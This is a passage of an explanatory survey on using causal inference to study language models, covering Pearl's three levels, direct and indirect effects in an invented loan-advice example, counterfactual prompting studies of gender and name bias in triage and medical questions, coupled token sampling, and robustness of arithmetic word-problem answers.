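# Causal inference methods for analysing reasoning, bias and generalisation in language models

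## What makes a question about a language model a causal question?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how changing one thing affects another. Medical researchers use it to find out whether a drug works, and economists use it to find out whether a job training scheme raises wages. In recent years researchers have also applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because much of what people want to know about them concerns cause and effect. For example, they ask whether an applicant's name changed the model's advice, whether the reasoning the model wrote out led to its answer or only accompanied it, and whether different training texts would have produced a less biased model. These questions are causal because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which a record of the model's past answers doesn't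 show, however long it is.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt (the text that the user supplies) enters the network as a row of tokens, and a stack of layers turns each token into successive lists of numbers, the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what causal inference can do for research on the insides of models, write this as a recursion: the activations at each layer are a fixed function of the activations at the layer before. Training sets the constants in those functions, the model's weights. At the end of the stack the network produces a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

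P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. If "approve" has a score of 2, "refuse" has a score of 1, and these are the only possible tokens, then "approve" gets a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 0.5. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this process until it draws a token that marks the end.

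Because a language model's output is sampled, the same prompt can produce an approval on one run and a refusal on the next, even though the model hasn't changed. A different token early in an answer can also change the rest of it. One answer to each of two prompts is therefore poor evidence that the difference between the prompts affected the answer. Experimenters either use the model's probabilities for each answer directly or run each prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears.

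### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses some requests and complies with others.

An associational question is whether a model's activations at a given layer predict refusal. To answer it, a researcher runs many prompts, records the activations (x) and whether the model refuses (y), and checks whether P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x is observed, differs from P(y). Even if it does, the activations may not cause refusal, since something computed earlier may affect both.

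To intervene, a researcher replaces the activations with a chosen value, runs the rest of the network, and compares how often the model refuses with and without the replacement. Pearl writes the outcome under an intervention as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets X to x. A difference in refusal rates shows that changing the activations changes refusal on the prompts tested.

A counterfactual question concerns a single case that has already turned out one way. For example, if a user's prompt got a harmful answer from the model, we can ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that same prompt. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the general notation P(Y(x) | X = x′), which is the distribution Y would have under do(X = x) among cases where X was in fact x′.

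Evidence from one level does not answer questions at the level above it, even when it comes from a perfect experiment. Suppose a model advises approval in 50 per cent of runs with one name on the form and in 60 per cent with another. The average effect of the name is 10 points, but the share of runs in which the other name would have changed the answer could be one in ten or nine in ten. It is one in ten if every run that ended in approval with the first name would also have done so with the second. It is nine in ten if the swap turns half of all runs from refusal to approval and four in ten from approval to refusal. The share is therefore not identifiable, which means that the available evidence and assumptions do not fix it to a single value. Pearl (2009) makes the same point in *Causal inference in statistics* with a drug trial in which the two arms have equal death rates, although the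 drug may have killed many patients and saved as many others.

Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about model internals remain largely unverifiable. That seems right for claims about concepts ("had the model not taken the request for harmless"), because nobody knows for certain which numbers to set, but it is too pessimistic about literal changes to a computation. A researcher who has the prompt, the weights and the random numbers of a run can repeat the run with one value changed and observe the result. She must say what she holds fixed, including the rule that turns random numbers into tokens, because two rules can give identical probabilities but different counterfactual outputs for the same run.

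Papers often use evidence from one level to support a claim at another. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the method supported. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely, so it measures the papers' wording more than the soundness of their findings.

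### A worked example: loan advice

Suppose a bank asks a language model for advice on 1,000 loan files. The numbers in this example are invented. Each file gives the applicant's name and existing debts. Half of the names are typical of group A and half of group B. The files come from two branches. Most applicants at the northern branch have group A names and small debts, while most at the southern branch have group B names and large debts. For each file, the model writes a one-line note that rates the risk as low or high, then advises approval or refusal.

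| Branch | Name | Files | Advice to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | 400 | 87% |
| North | B | 100 | 70% |
| South | A | 100 | 57% |
| South | B | 400 | 40% |

Across both branches, the model advises approval for 81 per cent of applicants with group A names and 46 per cent of those with group B names. This 35-point gap is an association that combines any effect of the name with the effect of large debts, which group B files list more often.

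A causal graph sets out what might affect what. Here the arrows run from branch to name, from branch to debt, from debt to advice, from name to note, from note to advice, and from name straight to advice. An arrow only allows for an effect; as Pearl stresses, the commitments lie in the arrows that are missing. This graph has no arrow from debt to note, for instance, which is hardly realistic but keeps the sums short. A structural causal model adds to the graph a function and a random input u for each variable:

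branch = u₀

name = f₁(branch, u₁)

debt = f₂(branch, u₂)

note = f₃(name, u₃)

advice = f₄(name, debt, note, u₄)

The do-operator do(name = B) replaces the equation for the name with "B" and leaves the other equations alone, so the branch no longer influences the name. The bank puts a group B name on all 1,000 files and runs them, then does the same with a group A name. With 500 files from each branch, the approval rate is (87 + 57) / 2 = 72 per cent under do(name = A) and (70 + 40) / 2 = 55 per cent under do(name = B). The effect of the name is 17 points, about half of the observed gap.

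Statisticians in another tradition describe the same experiment through potential outcomes. Each file has two of them: Y(A), the advice it would get with a group A name, and Y(B), the advice it would get with a group B name. The average treatment effect is the mean difference,

ATE = E[Y(B) − Y(A)] = 55% − 72% = −17 points.

In Pearl's framework, a potential outcome is the solution of the altered equations with the random inputs unchanged, so the vocabularies of potential outcomes and structural equations are compatible.

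The branch is a confounder in this example: it affects both the supposed cause (the name) and, by way of debt, the outcome. A bank that had only the old records could still recover the 17 points by comparing names within each branch and averaging the differences over the branches, which is the adjustment formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s)

with s standing for the branch. The gap is 17 points in the north and 17 in the south. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, set out what such a calculation takes for granted. Within a branch, the name must be independent of the potential outcomes, so there can be no further confounder (ignorability). Each branch must have files with both kinds of name (positivity). And the outcome seen with a given name must be the one that setting the name would have produced, with no hidden versions of the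 treatment and no influence of one file on another (consistency). Randomising the names secures ignorability and positivity. It does not secure consistency.

An analyst also can't tell from the records which variables to adjust for. The risk note, like the branch, is correlated with both the name and the advice, so an analyst who looked only at correlations might adjust for it too. Because the note is a consequence of the name, adjusting for it would remove part of the effect she wanted to measure. Pearl concludes that statistical methods alone cannot detect confounding; somebody has to judge which variables cause which.

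### Direct and indirect effects

The note is a mediator, a variable through which the name affects the advice. Someone who wants to repair the model needs to know whether the name affects the advice through the note or by another route, because that determines whether to correct the notes or the step from note to advice. A similar distinction matters in law. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) cites a US appeals court that described the issue in employment discrimination as what the employer would have done if the employee had been of another race and all else had been equal.

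To separate the two routes the bank runs further experiments in which it sets the note as well as the name. Averaged over all files, the invented results are these:

| | Name A | Name B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that rate the risk as high | 20% | 50% |
| Approval after a low-risk note | 80% | 70% |
| Approval after a high-risk note | 40% | 40% |

Write M(A) for the note that the model produces with a group A name and M(B) for the note it produces with a group B name. Pearl's definitions for a change from A to B are:

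Total effect = E[Y(B)] − E[Y(A)]

Direct effect = E[Y(B, M(A))] − E[Y(A)]

Indirect effect = E[Y(A, M(B))] − E[Y(A)]

To find the direct effect, we change the name but keep the note as it would have been with the original name. Approval is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 per cent, so the direct effect is 64 − 72 = −8 points. To find the indirect effect, we keep the original name but change the note to what it would have been with the other name. Approval is then 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 per cent, so the indirect effect is 60 − 72 = −12 points.

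The direct effect of 8 points and the indirect effect of 12 add up to 20, but the total effect is only 17. A group B name lowers approval only after a low-risk note, and group B names lead to fewer low-risk notes, so changing both the name and the note lowers approval by less than the sum of the two separate drops. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. Here, if the name stays at B and the note goes back to what it would have been with A, approval rises from 55 to 64 per cent, which gives a total effect of −8 − 9 = −17 points. The direct and indirect effects simply add up in linear systems, where each cause contributes a fixed amount whatever the others do. Neural networks are not linear, so a statement that "half of the bias runs through the written reasoning" is ambiguous until its author says whether the name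 or the note changes first. In this example, the part that runs through the note is 9 or 12 of the 17 points, depending on the order.

One can also fix the note at a single value for everybody and measure the effect of changing the name. Pearl calls this the controlled direct effect, and he calls the quantities defined above natural effects. In the example, the controlled direct effect is −10 points with a low-risk note and zero with a high-risk one. The natural direct effect is the average of these two values, weighted by how often each note occurs with a group A name (0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × 0 = −8).

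### From statistics to language processing

The ideas come from several fields. The geneticist Sewall Wright combined causal diagrams with equations in 1921. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923, and Donald Rubin developed them from 1974 on for studies with and without randomisation. In the 1990s Pearl combined graphs, equations and potential outcomes in the structural causal model. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the direct effect in its present form in 1992 and called it "pure". *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) records that Pearl took over their definition and renamed it "natural". It also records the objection that, although researchers in Neyman's tradition wanted every causal quantity to correspond to some experiment, Y(B, M(A)) does not seem to, because no patient can both take a drug and not take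 it.

Causal researchers first used text as data about people. Surveys by Egami and colleagues in 2018 and by Keith and colleagues in 2020 covered the use of documents in causal studies, for example when the topic of a post confounds the effect of its author's gender on the replies. In 2021, Feder and colleagues added a second use, applying causal reasoning to make language-processing systems more robust and easier to explain. This second kind of work was still new, and *CausaLM* (2020), a study of what a network would have predicted had the text lacked some concept, described earlier causal work on explaining such networks as rare, with a study by Vig and colleagues as the exception. By 2024 there was enough of it for Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration*, to sort the attempts at explanation into those that alter the prompt, those that alter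 the network's inner components, and those that try to summarise how the network works as a causal graph.

### Where to intervene

As subjects for experiments, language models have advantages that no patient has. A researcher can run the same file twice, with and without the change, from exactly the same starting point. The first run leaves no memory behind to spoil the second. If she has the weights she can also read every activation and set any of them to any value. Pearl noted that repeated tests on the same individual are rarely feasible, which is why natural direct effects in medicine rest on assumptions that nobody can test. With the loan model the bank takes the note written for a group A name, pastes it into the run with a group B name, and reads the advice. Neyman's followers should have no complaint about that. (Commercial services give up some of these advantages: they often withhold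 the weights, replace models without much notice, and do not always reproduce an answer even at temperature zero.)

This control does not settle what the experimenter has changed. The do-operator sets exactly one variable by definition, but an edit to a text or a network may set several. A first name can signal ethnicity, sex, age and social class, so an effect of the name does not establish an effect of ethnicity. In a simple example from Feder and colleagues, a forum randomly assigns male and female icons to posts, but the female icons come in red and blue, the colours have different effects, and nobody recorded the colour. The result is ambiguous even though the randomisation was flawless. Joshi and colleagues warn that the outcome of overwriting an activation inside the network may reflect where the new value came from or how strongly the researcher applied it, and that whether such an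 experiment identifies a mechanism is a separate question.

Researchers make such edits in four places. The prompt is the easiest to edit, because the experimenter only needs to be able to send the model two texts. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, calls this kind of research behavioural, since it works from inputs and outputs, and contrasts it with intrinsic research on the model's internal states. To edit the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer (the risk note is a very short one), the experimenter keeps the prompt, changes a step, and lets the model continue from the changed text. To edit activations, she keeps the text as it is and changes numbers inside the network, for which she needs the weights.

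Intervening on training data takes the most compute, because measuring how a set of documents affected a model requires training it again without them. The comparison is then between whole models rather than single answers, and since training is partly random, one model of each kind may not be enough. Joshi and colleagues list inputs, activations, representations (activations re-expressed in a form that may be easier to interpret) and weights as targets for intervention, but not training data or the chain of thought. Editing the weights directly takes less compute than retraining, but it answers a different question, which is how the model behaves with different weights, regardless of how it might have acquired them.

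The four places lie along one causal path. Training data shapes the weights, and the weights and prompt determine the activations. The activations give the probabilities from which the program draws the chain of thought and then the answer, one token at a time, feeding each token back in as input. A change at any point can affect everything after it but nothing before it. If the bank swaps the name and the advice changes, it still does not know whether the name affected the advice through the note. If it rewrites the note and the advice changes, it knows that notes affect the advice, but not whether names affect the notes.

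## How can one factor in a prompt be changed and its effect isolated?

The most common causal experiment on a language model is to edit one attribute in a prompt, keep the rest the same, and compare the answers. The bank in the loan example did this when it put a group B name on every file, and audits of hiring decisions and studies that reword moral dilemmas use the same design. Researchers call the method counterfactual prompting, although it directly measures the effect of an intervention on the text. They often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the edit changes the model's answer.

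Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, applied the method to triage, the step at which an emergency department decides how urgently each patient needs care. They used records from a Boston hospital to make 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differ in gender and first name, and asked five models to rate each patient from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The swap changed the rating in 9.9 per cent of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the steadiest model, and in 43.8 per cent for Nemotron-3-Super, the least steady. For Gemini-3-Flash it changed the rating in 11.7 per cent of pairs, compared with about 0.4 per cent when a prompt was simply repeated. The edit clearly affects the ratings, but it is harder to say whether gender does, because the first name changes too.

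### Every edit is a compound treatment

An experimenter can change a patient's gender in a prompt by replacing "male" with "female", swapping the pronouns, changing the first name, or doing all of these. Each version also unintentionally changes other things, such as how common the phrase is in ordinary text or what the name suggests about the patient's age. Epidemiologists call an intervention of this kind a compound treatment. The choice of version doesn't matter if all the versions would lead to the same outcome. This assumption, called treatment variation irrelevance, is part of the consistency condition from the loan example. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that experimenters cannot take it for granted with language models. If "she" and "female patient" change the answer by different amounts, "the effect of gender" has no single value until the experimenter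 specifies the words.

The triage study shows how much the version of the edit can matter. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two members of a pair different ratings, it rated the woman as the less urgent case 2.15 times as often as the man. For Gemini-3-Flash, the ratio was 1.34. When Young and Matthews changed the gender but kept the name, DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.57, but Gemini's fell to 1.00. A test of Gemini using only this second edit would therefore have found no tendency to under-rate women's urgency.

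Changing the group named in a template, a ready-made sentence with a gap for the name of a group, can also change how unusual the sentence is. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, filled templates with six ethnic labels and had older models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. With the label "White", most of the models wrongly classified sentences as negative more often than average. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that this reflects the unusual wording rather than a bias against white people. American writers seldom mention that somebody is white, so "a White cartoonist" is unusual text, which may produce unusual predictions. This explanation is plausible, but they leave a direct test to later work. Such a test might use equally rare labels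 that have nothing to do with ethnicity. Without one, it is risky to dismiss a bias score because it points in an unexpected direction.

Some attributes, such as the tone of a film review, can't be changed by swapping a few words. Experimenters usually have another language model rewrite the text, but it may also correct typing errors and tidy the style. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for reward models, the networks that score answers during chatbot training, by rewriting each text twice and comparing the two rewrites. Suppose a positive tone is worth 2 points and correct spelling 1 point. A negative review full of errors scores 0, and its positive rewrite, with the errors corrected, scores 3. The difference of 3 overstates the effect of tone. If the model then rewrites the positive version to be negative again, the result scores 1, because the spelling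 stays correct. The two rewrites differ by 2 points, which is the effect of tone alone.

Reber and colleagues proved that this estimate is correct on average under two conditions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewriting, and they must add to the score in the same way whatever the tone. A model breaks the first condition if it lengthens reviews when it makes them positive and shortens them when it makes them negative.

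### Baseline edits

To isolate the effect of changing a patient's gender, Yang and colleagues compared it with the effect of an edit of the same size that preserves the meaning. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and left out those in which the patient's gender was relevant. Swapping the gender terms changed 14.9 per cent of the answers from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights, while paraphrasing one sentence of each question changed 14.1 per cent. If the two kinds of edit had equal effects, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 27 per cent of such experiments (p = 0.27). In a version with 70 billion weights, gender swaps changed 7.4 per cent of the answers and paraphrases changed 6.0 per cent. That gap is small, but it would be less likely to arise if the edits had equal effects (p = 0.04).

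Comparing a targeted edit with a paraphrase is fair only if the two change a similar share of the text. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase patient descriptions, increasing the share of tokens changed from 5 to 60 per cent, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6 to 14 per cent on one question and from 5 to 13 per cent on another. They therefore measured the share of tokens that each targeted edit changed and gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that share. If every attempt failed, they used the closest one below the target. In one 58-token description, for example, the gender swap changes a single token, and the matched paraphrase changes "somewhat" to "fairly".

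They then re-examined a claim by Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) that changes of gender and style sway models more than they sway doctors. The evidence came from MedPerturb, a dataset of patient descriptions. The edits swap the gender markers, remove them, add hesitant phrases such as "maybe", or add exclamations and other colourful language. For each of 100 patients, the model answers three questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests or a specialist. Four edits, three questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change gave 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. After correction for the number of tests, 5 were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

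Even those 5 are slightly less secure than they look, because colourful rewriting can change the text so heavily that no paraphrase matches it. Most baseline edits came close to their targets, but some fell far short. For the gender edits, 98 per cent of the paraphrases matched, and no gender result was significant. The comparison with doctors remains open because it would also require knowing how often paraphrasing the description changes doctors' advice.

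A test this strict might miss everything, so Yang and colleagues ran two controls. In the positive control, they swapped the gender terms and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped for 87 per cent of patients and the larger model's for 96 per cent. In the negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect beyond that of paraphrasing, and the fifth only just crossed the conventional significance threshold (p = 0.046), which can easily happen by chance among several tests. The positive control confirms that the method detects an enormous effect, but it is little evidence that the method detects moderate ones.

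### Flips, divergences and direction

How small an effect the method can detect depends on the measure of change. Suppose that the probability of "yes" is 0.95 with the original prompt and 0.85 after the edit. "Yes" is still the likelier answer, so the flip rate counts no change, even though the probability of "no" has tripled. A divergence compares the whole distributions. Yang and colleagues use two, the Kullback-Leibler and the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

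KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / Q(k)]

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here P and Q are the probabilities of the answers before and after the edit, and M is the average of P and Q. In the example,

KL = 0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.85) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.15) = 0.073

and JSD = 0.021, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Neither number gives the direction of the change. The JSD would be the same if the probability had risen from 0.85 to 0.95. The log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], do have a direction, and in the example they fall from 2.94 to 1.73. A regression estimates the average shift β from

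change in log-odds = β × d + error

with d = +1 when the edit makes the person female and d = −1 when it makes the person male. If the swaps raise the log-odds as often as they lower them, β is close to zero, however large the individual changes are.

In simulations with known effects, the two divergences detected moderate effects reliably, while the flip rate hardly did better than chance. The difference is greatest when a model gives nearly everybody the same answer. On the MedPerturb question about tests and specialists, Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 patients, so there were almost no flips to count.

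The clearest positive finding came from Bias-in-Bios, a set of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered terms. In the regression, making a biography female lowered the larger model's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far more than chance could explain. Yet the swaps flipped its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, which on its own would suggest practically no bias. A shift of 0.5 lowers the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 per cent when the model is evenly split, but it rarely is. Its log-odds have a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift that small seldom changes the answer.

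Yang and colleagues used DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, to compare 14 changes of age, race or gender with a reference profile, a white man of 60. None of the 14 contrasts differed significantly from paraphrasing on either Llama model, although making the person Black raised the log-odds of "yes" on Llama 3.1 70B by 1.00 on average, twice the shift in Bias-in-Bios.

The two findings come from different tests. For DiscrimEval, Yang and colleagues tested whether a change of profile altered the answers more than a paraphrase did. They did not test whether it moved them consistently in one direction. If paraphrases raise the log-odds by 1 in half of the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the other half, they match the profile change in size but average out to nothing. The result of 0 out of 14 is therefore compatible with a consistent preference, and a comparison of the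 average signed shifts would be a better test of one. (Nor does it contradict the original audit, which found discrimination in a different model, Claude 2.0.)

The direction of the flips also helps in interpreting the triage figures. Nemotron-3-Super, which had the highest flip rate, rated the woman as less urgent 0.92 times as often as the man. This ratio is close to even, so most of its flips look like general instability. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 is harder to attribute to instability, because random changes of rating would favour women as often as men.

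A further reanalysis, of the Q-Pain dataset on pain treatment, provides weaker evidence. In GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, and for 4 of those 5, a paraphrase alone also had a significant effect. Two significant effects can differ in size, so this does not show that the demographic effects were no larger than the paraphrase effects. In regressions that compared the two, Black and Asian patients had no significant disadvantage relative to white patients in GPT-2 Large or in two Qwen3 models.

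### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase may alter the meaning. In a medical description, a slight rewording can shift the emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable, and a different answer is then justified. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, this raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. Many of the style effects in MedPerturb became significant when they changed the baseline from a paraphrase to the original prompt with an irrelevant sentence about a family member added in front, probably because the style edits changed far more tokens than the added sentence did. The gender effects were insignificant with both baselines, which makes that result more credible.

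The samples are small, with 100 patients in MedPerturb and 70 scenarios in DiscrimEval. Even with the 919 MedQA questions, the extra flips due to gender on the smaller model could plausibly lie anywhere from about −2 to +3 percentage points, judging by the p-value. To argue that an effect is absent, a researcher would have to decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then show that the interval excludes effects of that size. The divergences and the regression also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

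A more basic limit is that the baseline only tests whether a model is more sensitive to gender than to paraphrasing. That comparison helps explain the model's behaviour, but it is not enough to decide whether to use the model. A patient who gets a less urgent rating because the form is marked "female" is no better off if a paraphrase could have had the same effect, so both kinds of instability count against using the model.

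### Sampling noise and coupled runs

Paraphrases control for sensitivity to wording but not for randomness in token sampling. If the probability of "yes" is 0.95, two runs of the same prompt give different answers 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 per cent of the time. In a further test on MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and found that answers to the edited and original prompts differed by more than this noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. These included gender swaps on two of the three questions for Llama 3.1 70B. Only 2 of the 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues point out that differences between the two tests may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2, but repeated runs alone cannot separate the effect of an attribute from the effect of its wording.

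Another way to deal with the noise is to use the same noise in both runs. The Gumbel-max model makes this precise. At each step it draws a random number gᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ) with uᵢ uniform between 0 and 1, and selects the token with the highest value of

ln pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is the token's probability. This rule selects each token with exactly its probability. Once the noise is fixed, nothing else is random, so a researcher can change the prompt, keep the noise and obtain one definite counterfactual text.

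Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give an example in which an edit changes the probabilities of two tokens, A and B, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. If the original run produced A, the coupled run must also produce A, because the edit made A more likely and B less likely. A fresh run would produce B 30 per cent of the time. The coupled run has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the original only if the edit has made it more likely relative to the original. Over many runs, the token differs in 10 per cent of coupled pairs and 46 per cent of independent pairs.

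The same method works on whole texts. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated everything after that sentence. With fresh noise, the story differed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but the ending changed from Lyra losing everything to Maeve getting her lost love back. They also had the model invent census records and changed each person's sex. Most people changed from male to female had the same income or a lower one, and most changed from female to male had the same income or a higher one, although the men and women in the original records had the same median income.

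This procedure requires a record of the noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) showed how to apply it without that record, using only the finished text and the model. The token chosen at each step must have had the highest total of model score and noise, so they sample noise values that satisfy this condition and rerun the altered model with them. They found that alterations inside a network meant to affect only gender also changed unrelated parts of its texts.

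Coupling can also save runs. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used it to compare different models on the same questions. If R and R′ are the two models' scores, then

Var(R − R′, independent noise) = Var(R − R′, shared noise) + 2 Cov(R, R′, shared noise)

so sharing the noise helps whenever the models tend to be right and wrong together. The same arithmetic applies to two prompts. In the example of A and B, the variance falls from 0.45 to 0.09, and a fifth of the runs give the same precision. On real benchmarks Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples. The average difference between two models is the same with either method. When a judge compares the answers of more than two models in pairs, however, the two methods can rank the models differently even with unlimited data.

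A counterfactual for a single text needs a stronger assumption than these averages do, because it depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. In the earlier example with approval rates of 50 and 60 per cent, changing the name could alter the decision in anywhere from one in ten to nine in ten runs. Assuming a Gumbel-max model gives the lowest value, one in ten, without any new evidence. This assumption is justified if the program samples in this way, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues report that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, does. For a commercial model with an unknown sampler, the assumption is only a convention.

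Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects the convention and treats each draw as truly random. The original answer then carries no information about what another prompt would have produced, so one generates counterfactuals by simply running the model on the new prompt. Beckers also shows that counterfactual stability does not single out the Gumbel-max model. In one example, two outcomes have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 under the new conditions. Stability excludes neither, but the Gumbel-max model changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, a change that nothing in the observed outcome justifies. Both approaches give the same probabilities for each prompt, so they agree on average effects but can differ on whether a particular applicant would have got a different answer.

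Keeping the same token can also change the decision. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Coupling makes "2" more likely again, even though it is now the bold choice instead of the cautious one. The paper proposes inferring the counterfactual for a category, such as cautious or bold, and then choosing among the options that fit it. This method needs only sampled answers, but a person or another model has to choose the categories, and different categories can give a different counterfactual.

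## Do models solve word problems from the mathematics or from the wording?

Yang and colleagues needed paraphrases as a comparison because nobody can say in advance how much a model's answer should change when an experimenter swaps a patient's gender. In school arithmetic, by contrast, the mathematics determines which edits should change the answer. If Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, he has 25. Changing the numbers to 10 and 15 should leave the answer at 25, and changing only the 12 to 20 should make it 33.

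*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measures how a model's answers respond to edits to a word problem. A model is sensitive if its answer changes when an edit changes the correct result, and robust if its answer stays the same when the correct result does. A model that works from the mathematics should be both, whereas one that answers "25" to every problem is perfectly robust but not sensitive.

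### A causal graph of a word problem

Stolfo and colleagues split a problem into a text template T and the numbers N (the operands) that fill its gaps. The template determines the operations O, here a single addition, and the surface wording S, which covers everything irrelevant to the arithmetic, such as Mark and his trees. The operations and numbers together determine the correct result G. The last variable, R, is the model's answer.

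In the graph, the desirable path runs from the operations and numbers to the correct result (G), and from there to the model's answer (R). Other arrows run directly to the answer from the numbers and from the wording. For instance, a model might favour certain numbers because they are common in its training data. The correct result is an unusual mediator because the model never reads it and may never compute it. The arrow from G to R stands for whatever part of the model's behaviour depends on the numbers only through their correct result.

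Let P be the model's probabilities for each possible answer before the edit, P′ the probabilities after it, and δ a measure of the difference between them. The total effect of the numbers averages δ over new numbers n′ drawn at random:

TE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn from P(N)

For the direct effect, the experimenter draws only from numbers that give the same correct result g:

DE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn from P(N | G = g)

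The simplest δ is 1 if the model's most likely answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is a flip rate. Suppose a model answers 25 to 12 + 13, 24 to 10 + 15 and 33 to 20 + 13. Changing the numbers to 10 and 15 adds 1 to the direct-effect count, and changing them to 20 and 13 adds 1 to the total-effect count. For the total effect, Stolfo and colleagues in practice drew only numbers that changed the result, so a perfect solver would score 1 there and 0 on the direct effect. A model that guesses scores close to 1 on both, so the gap between the two matters more than either score.

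This δ doesn't check whether the new answer is correct. A second measure does, by comparing the probabilities of the old result g and the new result g′:

δ = ½ × [(P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′)]

As an invented example, suppose changing 12 to 20 lowers the probability of 25 from 0.60 to 0.02 and raises the probability of 33 from 0.01 to 0.50. The two fractions are 29 and 49, and their mean, δ, is 39. Because the measure is a ratio, it can be very large even when the model's most likely answer is wrong both before and after the change.

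### Why the operations resist isolation

The same two formulas apply to the text. Stolfo and colleagues find the direct effect of the wording by changing the story but keeping the numbers and the operation. In one pair of problems, a shop orders 6 cases of 17 T-shirts in the first, and 17 friends each need 6 roller coaster tickets in the second. Both answers are 102. They find the total effect of the text by changing the operation as well. In one problem, Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles, so Charles has 17. In the other, Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6, so she has 29.

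They could not change the operation alone, because a prompt expresses addition or subtraction through its words. Their replacement templates therefore changed the story along with the operation. They instead compare the total effect of the text with the direct effect of the wording. This comparison is informative, but the difference between the two is not the effect of the operation, because an answer that either change alone would flip is counted only once in the total. Suppose a new story alone changes the answer in 50 per cent of pairs, and a new story with a new operation changes it in 95 per cent. The difference is 45 points, yet the new operation alone might have changed 90 per cent of the answers.

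### What the GPT models did

Stolfo and colleagues used 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three. They tested 13 models: five versions of GPT-2, four EleutherAI models and four versions of GPT-3. They turned each question into an unfinished statement ("the number of trees that he will have is") and measured the probabilities the model gave to the numbers 1 to 300 as the next token, so the models had to answer without any written working.

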